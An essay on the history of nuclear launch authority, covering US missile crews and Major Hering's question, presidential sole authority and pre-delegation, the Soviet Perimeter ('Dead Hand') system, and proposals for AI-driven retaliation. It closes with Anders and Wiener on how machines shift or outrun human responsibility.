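The Air Force got missile crews to obey largely by drilling them. *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016) describes two or three months of training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, partly in a simulated launch centre, followed by another month or two at the crew's own base. Blair told Radiolab that the training had conditioned him and his colleagues "almost like a Pavlovian dog".

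Blair had some evidence for this from his own experience. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls a night in a Montana launch centre when an emergency message from the Pentagon ordered him and his crewmate to prepare to fire. They took the keys and codes out of the safe and strapped themselves into their chairs. This is one man's memory, and it doesn't show what he would have done if the launch order had followed.

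According to Free Press Houston's *War Games* (2007), the film *WarGames* (1983) opens with a missile crew receiving orders to fire at the Soviet Union, but its commander fails to launch. The order turns out to have been a test, which 22 per cent of crews have failed. NORAD responds by installing a computer called WOPR to take charge of launching.

No public record or testimony seems to support the 22 per cent figure, or the existence of any American plan to replace launch crews because they had failed such a test. A real experiment of this kind might well have stayed secret, so the lack of evidence doesn't disprove the story, but the only source that can be cited for it is a screenplay. Ordinary training could not have produced the figure, because a crew that knows it is in a simulator has no moral reason to refuse.

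The American military estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out. A 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, which now commands the nuclear forces, treats this probability as a quantity to measure (Hayes, 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*). Planners use figures like this to predict how much damage an attack would do. But such a figure would combine refusals with lost messages and mistakes, so it wouldn't show how often crews refuse.

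Even if the film's number were true, it would have been a weak reason to get rid of the crews. Either officer can block a launch, so a failure rate of 22 per cent could arise if only about 12 per cent of officers refused. If the missiles were divided equally among the crews, 78 of every 100 would still fly, which would give an attacker little encouragement. The film reportedly disturbed President Reagan, but in Hays's account he asked his advisers about the vulnerability of nuclear systems to cyberattack, not about reluctant crews.

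### Major Hering's question

A better-documented doubter was Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in the Vietnam War. In 1973 he was training at Vandenberg to become a launch officer, and he was satisfied with the checks on missile crews. Then the class discussed pre-emptive strikes, and he realised that nobody had mentioned a check on the president. After the lesson he asked the instructor how he could be sure that an order to launch was lawful and came from a sane president. The instructor asked him to put the question in writing.

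Hering wrote in his letter that he would turn his key if ordered, but with "a conflict of conscience", because he would be placing blind faith in one man's health, personality and politics. The Air Force removed him from the course about six days before graduation, as he remembers it, and told him he had no need to know. He answered that he did, "because I am a human being". At one point an official offered to tear up the question, but Hering still wanted an answer. An Air Force panel recommended his discharge, and he had to retire when his appeals ran out. He became a long-distance truck driver and later a counsellor, and volunteered for a year on a suicide crisis line.

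Accounts conflict on whether Hering would have fired. The general who commanded the Strategic Air Command wrote that he had examined the record, and that each time Hering promised to turn his key, he immediately added a condition, such as having to think the order legal or be convinced it was morally necessary. When Radiolab read him this statement, Hering said it was false and that he had only wanted to hear that some check existed. His letter supports him, but Slate reports that he also told the board of inquiry that his oath required him to carry out only lawful orders, which a commander could fairly take as a condition.

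Sonya McMullen, a launch officer from 1997 to 2001, explained that the question alarmed the Air Force because deterrence doesn't work if the other side doubts that the crews will respond. The same argument can support an automatic launcher, but the Air Force instead permanently disqualified Hering from its human reliability programme and selected officers who did not ask the question.

### Presidents

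The uncomfortable answer to Hering's question is that the president's sole authority to order a launch guarantees civilian control of the military but leaves the president unchecked. William Perry, Secretary of Defense from 1994 to 1997, told Radiolab that only the president can order a nuclear war and that nobody has the right to countermand the order. The Secretary of Defense can advise against it if the president happens to call, but the launch does not need the Secretary's agreement. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, also states that one person alone can order the use of the weapons.

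A coded lock does not protect against an unfit president, because his order authorises the crews to unlock the weapons. Davis (2019), a former Pentagon official, observes in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* that engineers worked mostly on carrying out whatever the president decided, and much less on ensuring that the decision was rational and well informed.

The matter became pressing in the summer of 1974, when President Nixon was drinking heavily and sleeping badly as the Watergate scandal worsened. Wellerstein says Nixon told two congressmen that he could go into the next room and pick up a telephone, and 20 minutes later 60 million people would be dead. In Slate's version, he said it at a White House dinner party, and the figures were 25 minutes and 70 million people.

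James Schlesinger, Richard Nixon's Secretary of Defense, reportedly told the military not to act on White House orders, especially about nuclear weapons, unless he or the Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, had cleared them. According to Davis, Schlesinger confirmed the story years later, but in an oral history interview he said he had only wanted to guard against hot-headed members of the White House staff. Davis suspects that Schlesinger was choosing his words carefully because he knew the constitutional limits of his authority. If he did give the instruction, it was an improvised rule that a president could have challenged. Davis proposes a formal rule requiring a president to get the agreement of an independent authority, such as congressional leaders, before using nuclear weapons first.

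Planners did more to prepare for a president who might hesitate or run out of time. They drew up strike options, attacks whose targets and weapons the staff had already chosen, so that the president only had to pick one. In the early 1970s the American war plan gave the president two basic choices in a nuclear attack, according to a New York Review of Books essay on Paul Bracken's 1983 book *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*. The president could release 70 to 80 per cent of the arsenal's explosive power or do nothing and absorb the blow. The Carter administration's directive PD-59 provided a wider range of options.

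A memorandum in the National Security Archive shows that in 1979 William Odom, of the White House national security staff, objected to a prepared option for launching while under attack because its targets would be "empty Soviet silos". Such an option saves time, but the president must still choose it, so it doesn't overcome his reluctance. That reluctance was probably a realistic worry. The essay on Bracken notes that organisers of nuclear war games generally had to order the players to start firing.

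### Generals whom presidents trusted

If Washington were destroyed, there might be no president to order a response. The United States prepared for this by giving some of its generals advance permission to fire, though it could have wired an automatic response into its missiles instead. This pre-delegation is strong evidence that American leaders did not simply trust machines more than people, and it sets them apart from the more centralised Soviet command.

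In May 1957 Eisenhower authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons when "the urgency of time and circumstances" did not allow a decision by the president or a stand-in. He wrote parts of the resulting instructions himself, and told his Secretary of Defense that he could not overemphasise the need for discretion in using them. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders had authority to launch nuclear weapons between his presidency and Gerald Ford's. The details were secret, but the principle was partly public. General Nathan Twining, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his 1966 memoirs that "common sense" required such delegation, so that the country would not die with its forces immobilised.

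Feaver and Geers think pre-delegation had advantages over the alternatives. It cost almost nothing compared with communications built to survive every possible attack. It also had a firm legal basis, because the officer would be following an instruction the president had already given. The constitutional line of succession runs through the Vice President, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate to the cabinet. Many of these successors might be dead or out of reach, and few were likely to know the war plans well enough to manage a nuclear war.

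The case was strongest for air-defence missiles with nuclear warheads, which had little time to hit a bomber. Even there Eisenhower was reluctant, partly because some of them threatened allied territory. At a meeting in June 1958 he cited the military theorist Clausewitz on war as a political act, and said civil authorities must be expected to seek control.

By 1968 the instructions also covered all-out attack. A plan called Furtherance provided, in certain circumstances, for "a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China" if the president had been killed or could not be found. That October, President Johnson's advisers recommended that commanders be able to direct the response at either country alone, and that they answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. The original plan had some of the rigidity of a machine. A general who followed it might have attacked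 a country that had done nothing, but unlike a set of if-then rules, he could have noticed the mistake.

Generals could also stretch their authority. In 1950 Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers, argued that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off, which would have been a first strike on his own judgement.

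Coded locks could not easily stop an officer with pre-delegated authority from ordering an unauthorised launch. To act when he can't reach the president, he must already have everything he needs to give a genuine launch order, so he can make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below him. Feaver and Geers conclude that pre-delegation helps ensure weapons can always be used when needed, but at the expense of civilian control and of ensuring they are never used without authorisation. They consider the risk tolerable only if the commanders are completely honest.

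It is uncertain how far down the chain of command this authority went. Bracken believed that if the Strategic Air Command lost contact with the president, it could act on its own, and that if its headquarters also fell silent, bomber pilots and missile crews could proceed. An enemy who destroyed the means of ordering a launch could then cause one. This conflicts with Carter's account, in which bombers turned back if they heard nothing. Perhaps the rule changed once an attack was under way, but neither Bracken nor Carter could publish the orders. The United States reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the permissions it had given in the 1950s, and the public does not know whether any remain.

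## Did the Soviet Union build a machine that could retaliate by itself?

Soviet leaders also had to plan for an attack that killed them, so their engineers built Perimeter, better known in the West as Dead Hand. Andersen's *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* gives the popular version. Once someone had switched the system on, it would fire every remaining Soviet missile at the United States if it lost contact with the Kremlin and detected signs of a nuclear explosion over Moscow.

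People who helped to build or command the Soviet missile forces have given other accounts. In some, a few officers in a bunker had to act before any missile launched. In others, engineers designed a fully automatic trigger, but the military rejected it. Nearly all of them spoke from memory, years later.

### From the first alarm to the last missile

Until the late 1960s, Soviet planners gave little thought to how orders would travel during a nuclear attack. They assumed that a crisis would leave time to send instructions or, if necessary, delegate launch authority. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) traces the change to a government commission that recommended absorbing a first strike and then retaliating. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and the Soviet Union had no radars abroad to give it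 early warning. But the plan made sense only if a launch order could get through after warheads had landed.

In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels that a launch order would use. Podvig thinks that the General Secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff all had to join the conference call that decided whether to send it. He is almost certain that the General Secretary, unlike an American president, could not order a launch alone.

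If one combines the main accounts, Perimeter's part in a war would have gone roughly as follows:

1. The leaders receive warning of an attack and send the preliminary command, which also empowers a reserve command post to act if they die.
2. Sensors search for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil by their light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure.
3. Equipment tests the links to the political leadership and to the General Staff's main command post.
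4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to the officers on duty in the reserve post.
5. Command rockets take off, carrying radio transmitters, and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

As long as the Soviet leaders were alive, the decision to retaliate was theirs. They could wait for explosions to confirm an attack and still choose not to respond. Podvig reports that they might have assumed a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, was an accident and not retaliated.

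According to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student essay that relies heavily on David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, three duty officers worked in the reserve post, a spherical bunker deep under the Urals. The launch crews at the missile fields had no part in the final step. Blair (1993) writes in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the rockets would have signalled the missiles directly during a flight of about 30 minutes, and that even truck-mounted missiles would have fired without any action by their crews.

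On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two long-range missiles, fired 40 minutes apart in a test of the system, and at first noticed nothing odd. Blair later learned from Russians who had designed and operated the system, and from American officials who confirmed key details, that the first missile had transmitted the launch order to the second. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent an activating message to a radio station near Moscow. The station transmitted the order to launch a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, and the rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to Kamchatka.

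The test showed that a launch order could travel from the radio station to a distant missile with no local crew involved. It could not show that the sensors would have produced such an order by themselves, because there was no nuclear explosion for them to detect. In his account of the exercise, Blair does not say whether anyone at the radio station could have stopped the order.

Beudot, following Hoffman, writes that research on Perimeter began in 1974, and that the system was first tested in 1984 and entered service in 1985. A Soviet general, Varfolomei Korobushin, told an American interviewer that in 1977 his side had developed a system for ordering launches, but he may have meant only the command rockets. Perimeter seems to have remained in use after the Soviet Union collapsed. Andersen quotes the commander of Russia's missile forces as saying in 2011 that the system was on "combat duty",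 and a former commander as saying in 2018 that it had been improved.

### Who was in a position to know?

Much of the testimony comes from Soviet officials whom John Hines, a former American army officer and government analyst, sought out as the Cold War ended. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects the interviews for the Pentagon. Three of its witnesses contradict one another about Perimeter's trigger. A fourth man, Valery Yarynich, described the system separately to Hoffman and to the journalist Nicholas Thompson.

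| Witness | Position | Account of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | General responsible for the rocket forces' control systems | Sensors would launch the command rockets without anyone pushing a button, but only after activation in a crisis |
| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of a missile research institute | He designed such a trigger; the chief of the General Staff rejected it |
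| Andrian Danilevich | General and strategist on the General Staff | The military explored automatic systems, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped work |
| Valery Yarynich | Colonel in the rocket forces and General Staff who helped to build Perimeter | Officers in the bunker had to make the final decision |

Korobushin has excellent credentials as a witness, but the record of his December 1992 interview is weaker evidence. It is a summary that one of Hines's colleagues wrote from notes. The researchers normally tried to question people alone, but this interview took place in the office of Vitalii Kataev, a former party official, who joined in. Korobushin mentioned the system when Hines asked about PD-59, the Carter administration's directive on nuclear strategy, which press reports had linked to early attacks on Soviet leaders. He replied that PD-59 would have been "futile".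 He was a general making that point to an American, so he had a reason to present the Soviet response as unstoppable.

Nine months later Surikov gave Hines an account that is hard to reconcile with Korobushin's. Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed a trigger that used seismic, light and radiation sensors to launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or out of contact. His institute's director and the party secretary in charge of the arms industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, turned it down on Korobushin's advice. Surikov said the trigger "was never realized", which would mean that Korobushin had described to Hines a device he had helped to stop.

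Korobushin may have been bluffing, or another team may later have built something similar that Surikov never heard about. Korobushin may also have called the system automatic because missiles would launch without their crews, though his remark about the button is hard to reconcile with that reading. Surikov had less reason to mislead, since he was admitting that the generals had rejected his own work. Hines and colleagues infer that Akhromeev made his decision after he took over the General Staff in September 1984. The test that November was therefore quite possibly a trial of the rockets and radio links, at about the time the military was rejecting the automatic trigger.

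When the National Security Archive released the interviews, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) wrote in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that "several" witnesses had said the automatic trigger was deployed for use in crises. They cite four men, but two of them, Danilevich and Surikov, said the opposite, which seems to leave only Korobushin and Kataev. The agreement between Danilevich and Surikov does not settle the matter either. Hines (1995) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, that other Soviet generals regarded Danilevich as perhaps the most credible authority on the General Staff's strategic thinking, though Hines himself had come to see Danilevich as a collaborator in the research. Danilevich was also better placed to know what the General Staff wanted than what engineers had installed.

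ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) reports that Thompson interviewed Yarynich, who had worked on Perimeter, at length and concluded that the system was not totally automatic. Even in 1993, when Blair wrote of automatic launch, his article mentioned a "small team" at the radio station that would carry out certain mechanical procedures, so his later description of the system as semi-automatic is a smaller change than it sounds. It remains unsettled whether these people were there to make a decision or only to operate the equipment.

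Podvig reports that Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss an automatic mode, which the leadership would have switched on in a "threatening period" while notifying the enemy. According to the same documents, the idea lacked support at the top and the command system never operated that way. This documentary evidence fits the accounts of Danilevich, Surikov and Yarynich, and it deserves more weight than a remark made in an interview. Podvig still describes the crew's degree of autonomy as unknown.

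Most likely, the Soviet Union built and tested a semi-automatic system, and its military did not adopt the fully automatic version that its engineers designed. The launch itself was automatic, but if the leaders were dead, the officers in the bunker would probably have decided whether to start it. Nobody outside the system knows how free they were to refuse.

Hoffman and Yarynich agreed that there was a crew but disagreed about what it would do. Hoffman thought that well-drilled officers would naturally push the button once the items on a short checklist were complete. Yarynich called them a "last layer of sanity" and doubted that they would see any point in retaliating if half the globe had already been destroyed. The officers would have had little except the checklist to judge by, since the checklist applied only when they could no longer reach their superiors.

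By removing the missile crews from the last step, the designers reduced the number of people who could refuse to launch, but greatly increased the effect if one of the remaining few did. A crew at an ordinary missile field that refused to fire could keep only its own missiles on the ground, while a refusal by the officers in the Perimeter bunker would have stopped all the command rockets from flying.

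### What the Soviet leaders wanted from it

The usual explanation for Perimeter is fear of decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders before they can respond. In Korobushin's interview, Kataev said that the American Pershing II missiles in Western Europe could have been aimed only at the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. He and his colleagues in the party's defence department considered the early 1980s a pre-war period and organised night shifts so that someone was always on duty.

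If Hoffman is right to date the research to 1974, the Pershings cannot explain why the project began, because they arrived nine years later, though they may have made it seem more urgent. The earlier decision to ride out an attack is a better explanation for its origin. One document cited by Podvig assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A small surviving force could therefore be enough, provided somebody could order it to fire.

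Distrust of subordinates also played a part, though there is less evidence for this motive. Beudot, again drawing on Hoffman, reports that in exercises many Soviet officers who received a launch order telephoned headquarters to ask whether it was genuine. When the forces once went on high alert by accident, all but one officer either did nothing or called to check. These responses were sensible during a false alarm, but they would have been disastrous for retaliation if headquarters had been destroyed. Sending signals directly to the missiles avoided this problem. It also suited the General Staff, which feared that junior officers might launch on their own and withheld the unlock codes to prevent this.

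Podvig's reason for bypassing these officers is that an attack might kill them or cut them off, which has nothing to do with their loyalty or nerve. Distrust of the officers could have led to the same hardware, so we cannot infer from the hardware which reason mattered more. Surikov's institute and the party's head of the arms industry were enthusiastic about a fully automatic trigger, but the soldiers decided against it. Even if Soviet commanders distrusted their own officers, then, they appear to have distrusted an unsupervised machine more.

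Yarynich's more surprising justification was that Perimeter made war by mistake less likely. Suppose a leader receives a warning that has an even chance of being false. Without a backup, waiting might prevent any retaliation, so he has a strong reason to fire while he can. With Perimeter, he can send the preliminary command and wait. If the warning is false, no explosions follow and he can stand the system down. If it is true and he dies, the officers in the bunker can still retaliate.

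The argument is good, but it depends on several conditions. The leader must believe that the system will work. He must also activate it only for serious cause, and Podvig notes that the threshold for a preliminary command was not especially high because it was not a launch order. Each activation would remove a safeguard and make the forces readier to fire during a crisis, when broken communications and misread signals are most likely. Requiring both explosions and lost communications links guards against many false alarms. But a single accidental explosion near Moscow might cause both, and a fixed rule would not have allowed for the restraint that Podvig expected living leaders to show.

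Soviet leaders could still launch quickly with Perimeter in place. Korobushin said that his control systems were mainly meant to let them fire while enemy missiles were still on their way. By his figures, radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact. Even if the leaders took 10 minutes to decide, the order needed only 13 seconds to reach every launch site and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready, which left nearly three minutes. Podvig thinks that such a launch was technically possible but extremely risky, and that the leadership preferred to wait for explosions. Surikov said that truly knowledgeable people doubted the forces could survive an attack and preferred to strike first. Perimeter may have made waiting more attractive to leaders who trusted it, but evidently some people did not trust it.

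Some writers go further and argue that the leaders wanted relief from the decision itself. According to Beudot, one of Perimeter's benefits was that it took responsibility away from elderly and frightened men. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country from 1964 to 1982, had shown fear during a 1972 exercise. He heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industry. A general who was present said that Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a button, and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise.

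Nobody has produced an order or a memorandum connecting this scene with Perimeter, which began two years later. Burr and Savranskaya also report that Brezhnev became almost inactive after a stroke in January 1976, and that decisions about strategic weapons passed largely to the missile industry. His fear is evidence that he would have welcomed a way to avoid the decision to launch, but much weaker evidence that Perimeter's builders set out to give him one. The system did offer its users an easier decision, since sending a preliminary command "just in case" must feel very different from ordering the deaths of millions.

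Perimeter's secrecy also suggests that it was meant mainly to get an order through rather than to frighten an enemy. The proposed automatic mode, which the leadership rejected, would have come with an announcement. Even James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, was startled when Thompson told him about Perimeter, and said he hoped to God that the Soviets had been "more sensible than that".

### The American and British alternatives

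The United States had similar equipment. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System broadcast recorded orders in the way Ashton Carter described. From 1961 to 1990 the Strategic Air Command also kept an aircraft known as Looking Glass in the air around the clock, with a general and a battle staff aboard, so that no attack on the ground could destroy every command post. Korobushin said that American flying command posts were among the reasons he feared a first strike. He described the Soviet system of 1977 as "similar but better".

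American communications rockets were meant to send orders to people, such as bomber crews and launch officers, who would then carry them out. The staff of Looking Glass could also launch some land-based missiles by radio if the crews on the ground were dead, but an officer in the aircraft would still have to decide to do so, acting on orders or on authority granted in advance. Blair called this the American version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry" and more people who could order a launch. He pointed out that the conditions were much the same in both countries, with contact with the national leadership lost and nuclear explosions on home soil.

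The Soviet arrangement made it harder than pre-delegation did for an officer to start a war his government did not want. The officers in the bunker had no authority until the leaders granted it, and they could use it only if the leaders then disappeared. Whether they could have acted on a suspicion that something was wrong, as an American general could, depends on how freely they could decide, which Podvig could not determine.

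Britain's plan for an attack that destroys its government needs hardly any technology. Each new prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commanders of the missile submarines, and a copy stays in a safe aboard each boat. A commander opens it only if an attack has destroyed the government and killed both the prime minister and a chosen deputy. The letter may reportedly tell him to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement, or to place himself under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

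The letter resembles an automatic rule in that its author decides in advance how to respond to a war. Unlike Perimeter's checklist, it can order the commander not to retaliate. An enemy cannot know which order it contains, but few would attack on the assumption that it forbids retaliation. The arrangement also depends on having submarines, whose commanders can spend hours trying to establish whether Britain still exists. A government that relies on silos is under much more pressure to prepare a response that requires no deliberation.

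### A proposal for an American Dead Hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther, of the Louisiana Tech Research Institute, and Curtis McGiffin, of the Air Force Institute of Technology, proposed in War on the Rocks that the United States build its own automated retaliation system. They argued that new weapons were reducing the time a president would have to respond after an attack was detected. In Andersen's summary, they wanted to back up the American deterrent with an artificial intelligence that could make launch decisions at the speed of computation.

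This would be a more ambitious machine than Perimeter. The Soviet system dealt with short warning by waiting for nuclear explosions, which removed most of the doubt that an attack was real. An American system that had to launch missiles before enemy warheads reached them would have to act on satellite and radar reports instead, so it would have to automate the assessment of an attack as well as the response.

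O'Brien (2019) replied in the same magazine, in *Whither Skynet?*, that the danger was largely imaginary. Russia's new Avangard glider is harder to track than a ballistic missile but slower over a long flight, so it gives the American president more time. Its new nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, can threaten ports but not the headquarters of US Strategic Command in Nebraska. Submarines with cruise missiles could already threaten Washington during the Cold War. Even if Washington were destroyed, some American missile submarines would be at sea.

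Andersen takes the worry about time more seriously. He accepts that leaders have less time to decide than they once did, and thinks hypersonic missiles, a class that includes the Avangard, might halve it again. The two writers may have different attacks in mind. O'Brien is right about a glider launched from Russia, but a fast missile launched much closer would leave less time. Still, short flight times are an old problem, and the United States faced the threat of Soviet missile submarines near its coast without automating its response.

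O'Brien's other main objection is that such a machine might not get reliable information. Lowther and McGiffin pointed to the success of computers at the board game Go, but both players in Go can see every stone. Before a war, an enemy would feed false signals to American sensors, and once fighting began it would attack the satellites and communication lines that carried the data. A system that reacted to every gap in the data might launch by mistake. One built to ignore gaps might also ignore a real attack, and would then be no better than the people it had replaced. This objection is weaker against a simple device like Perimeter, which only had to detect whether bombs had exploded and whether anyone was answering, but Perimeter could not have saved missiles from a first strike.

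He suggested cheaper remedies, including more mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and letters of last resort on the British model. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was not persuaded either. He said that nobody could favour military AI more than he did, but that nuclear command was "the one area I pause". Michael Klare, who teaches peace and security studies, has warned that if several countries adopt such systems, the systems could start a "flash war" by reacting to each other as trading programs do in a sudden stock-market crash.

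People may want an automatic launcher in an emergency even if they would never endorse one in a policy paper. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, devised a crisis game in 2018. Groups had played it 115 times when Andersen wrote about it, and the players included former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers. They play an American president and cabinet who learn that an enemy is considering a nuclear first strike, and then that it has a cyberweapon that may stop the president's orders from reaching the missile crews.

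Schneider told Andersen that players chose, with surprising regularity, to fully automate the launch and let algorithms decide when to retaliate. She attributed this to "wishful thinking" by leaders who want less uncertainty and do not understand how uncertain the algorithms are. Other players gave launch authority to the officers at the missile sites. Andersen does not say in how many of the 115 games players chose full automation. The game was short and stressful, and players seldom specified how the automation would work or whether anyone could install it before the crisis ended. Their choice is therefore poor evidence of what a government would build with years to think about it. But the players were experienced, and they chose automation when they feared that their orders would not get through, the same fear that led to Perimeter.

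## Who warned that computers would relieve people of responsibility?

The players who automated the launch in Schneider's crisis game feared that their orders would not get through. Since the 1950s, critics have suspected that people hand dreadful decisions to machines for a less respectable reason, to avoid having to answer for them. Critics have also argued that people who act through machines come to feel less answerable, whatever their original motive.

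### Anders and the hands washed in innocence

The German-Jewish philosopher Günther Anders made both claims in 1956 in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, which came out in English only in 2025, as *The Obsolescence of the Human*. The book opens with the essay *Über prometheische Scham* (On Promethean Shame), about the embarrassment people feel beside the flawless things they make, and closes with an essay about the atomic bomb. Anders had fled the Nazis in 1933 and spent 14 years in the United States before settling in Vienna.

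In his essay on the bomb, Anders described a "Promethean gap", named after the Titan in Greek myth who gave people fire. People have several faculties, such as making, imagining, feeling and taking responsibility, and each has its own limit. Technology has greatly extended what we can make, while the other faculties have hardly grown. Anders wrote that we can murder thousands, imagine perhaps ten dead, and mourn or repent of one at most. He told of a bomber pilot who was asked what he had thought about during his flight. The pilot replied that he could not stop thinking about the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator.

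Anders also described a second mechanism, the division of labour, which, like the gap, does not require a computer. If the bomb were used, so many people would have contributed small steps that nobody would have done the deed itself. A specialist who sees only his own step counts as conscientious if he performs it well. Anders expressed this with the proverb "Dirt divided by a thousand is clean", which he attributed to Molussia, a country he had invented for a novel.

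Computers are a third mechanism. Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* quotes a translation in which they "whirr and hum and assume responsibility" while people stand by, "washing their hands in innocence". The operator who has switched on the calculation stops asking whether its goal can be justified, and distrusting the answer would seem like distrusting science. The machine can also weigh only finite quantities, so human lives enter the sum as an amount that some other amount can outweigh. Anders thought that this alone destroyed people on paper before any bomb actually destroyed them.

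Anders made a much bolder claim about why the machines exist, writing that people had built them to forestall the last danger of a call of conscience. He offered no design document, order or testimony to support this. The recorded reasons for building SAGE, which was under construction while he was writing, were practical. His passage on computers is better read as a guess about their effect, which is at least plausible. But he conceded that a complicated organisation would weaken moral inhibitions even without robots, so it is hard to say how much the computer adds.

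Anders did not think this excused anyone. He disliked talk of "the suicide of humanity" because it spread the guilt so widely that it gave those who controlled the bomb an alibi. The historian Jason Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, sees a related weakness in Anders's own theory. If a failure of imagination afflicts everyone regardless of rank, the theory does little to explain who profits from a technology or who could resist it. This matters for nuclear command because a president and a radar technician may be equally unable to picture a million deaths, but only the president can order a launch.

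### The general and the electric brain

Anders gave one historical case of a machine taking over a decision about war. He said it was an open secret that General Douglas MacArthur had proposed measures early in the Korean War that might have started a third world war. According to Anders, the people who took the decision away from MacArthur passed it to an "Electric Brain" instead of making it themselves, and fed the machine data on the American and enemy economies. Because the data had to be quantities, they left out the question of whether the war would be just. Within seconds the machine calculated that the war would lose money, which ended MacArthur's plan and his career.

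In Anders's account, MacArthur was overruled because he, too, had only a human brain. Anders insisted that nobody had any special reason to doubt MacArthur's intelligence. He also argued that anyone who shifts responsibility from another person to a device gives up their own too.

No known record supports the part of Anders's account about the computer, and his notes cite no source for it. President Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951, after the general publicly opposed the policy of limiting the war to Korea. Senate committees then questioned the people involved for weeks. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told them that MacArthur's strategy would have meant fighting the wrong war against the wrong enemy. Bradley and his colleagues gave this as their own military judgement and defended it in person, which is nearly the opposite of what Anders describes.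 Very few electronic computers existed at the time, and it is hard to see which of them could have calculated the profit and loss of a war with China.

The story's ending is true. In 1952 MacArthur became chairman of Remington Rand, an office-machine company that also made the UNIVAC computer. Anders suggested that the general had taken the job to get revenge on the machines. He admitted that this motive might be "Philosophy Fiction", but did not say the same about the computer's veto.

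Later readers have repeated the story. Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* reports, as Anders's view, that handing the decisions of war to machines began with MacArthur. It leaves out that the machine's answer in the story was no. Anders granted that this answer was more humane than the general's proposal and perhaps a great stroke of luck, but he thought the defeat lay in putting the question to a thing and waiting for its reply. Even if he was right about that, the episode itself needs better evidence.

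### The airman who felt guilty

In June 1959 Anders wrote to Claude Eatherly, a former American major who was a patient in a military hospital in Waco, Texas. On 6 August 1945 Eatherly had flown ahead to check the weather over Hiroshima and cleared the attack to proceed. *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* calls him the pilot of a supporting aircraft; he did not drop the bomb. After the war he attempted suicide and committed several crimes. The two men corresponded until 1961 and published their letters as a book, titled *Burning Conscience* in English.

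For Anders, Eatherly stood for a new kind of guilt. Bauer (2018) takes the title *Schuldlos schuldig im Zeitalter technischer Fernwirkungen* from the phrase "guiltlessly guilty" in the first letter. People can now be fitted into an action like screws into a machine, without seeing what the action will do. Anders asked how anyone could repent of 200,000 deaths, especially when his part in them had been so indirect. He thought the same thing could happen to any of us, and called his contemporaries "virtual Claudes".

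Eatherly's case does not fit well with the claim that technical distance numbs the conscience, because by his own account his was not numb. Paul Tibbets, who flew the aircraft that dropped the bomb, said for the rest of his life that he had no regrets. Both men did a routine job well from high above the city, so distance cannot fully explain what either of them felt. Anders might have answered that Eatherly broke down because he tried to feel in proportion to what he had done.

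In *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964), the journalist William Bradford Huie cast considerable doubt on Eatherly's own story. *Publishing Words to Prevent Them from Becoming True* (Costello, 2014) treats Anders mainly as an activist and examines how he tried to present Eatherly as a moral example and a symbol that could unite a movement. Anders picked Eatherly because of Eatherly's remorse, so we can learn little from his case about how most people react. The case also involved no computer, and nobody has suggested that the Air Force divided up the Hiroshima mission to spare its crews' feelings.

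### Too fast to stop

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and had worked on anti-aircraft fire control during the Second World War. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, he argued that however responsible people feel, they can lose control of a machine simply because they are slow. A driver who sees a wall too late hits it, even though the brakes work and he is willing to use them.

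Wiener wrote that if we start a machine whose action is so fast and irrevocable that we cannot step in before it has finished, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire. He was thinking partly of war, where strategists could train a machine on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Blätter's *Der Mensch und die kybernetische Maschine (I)* (2023), an older article from the German journal's archive, recalls his comparison with Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to work and cannot remember the words that would stop it.

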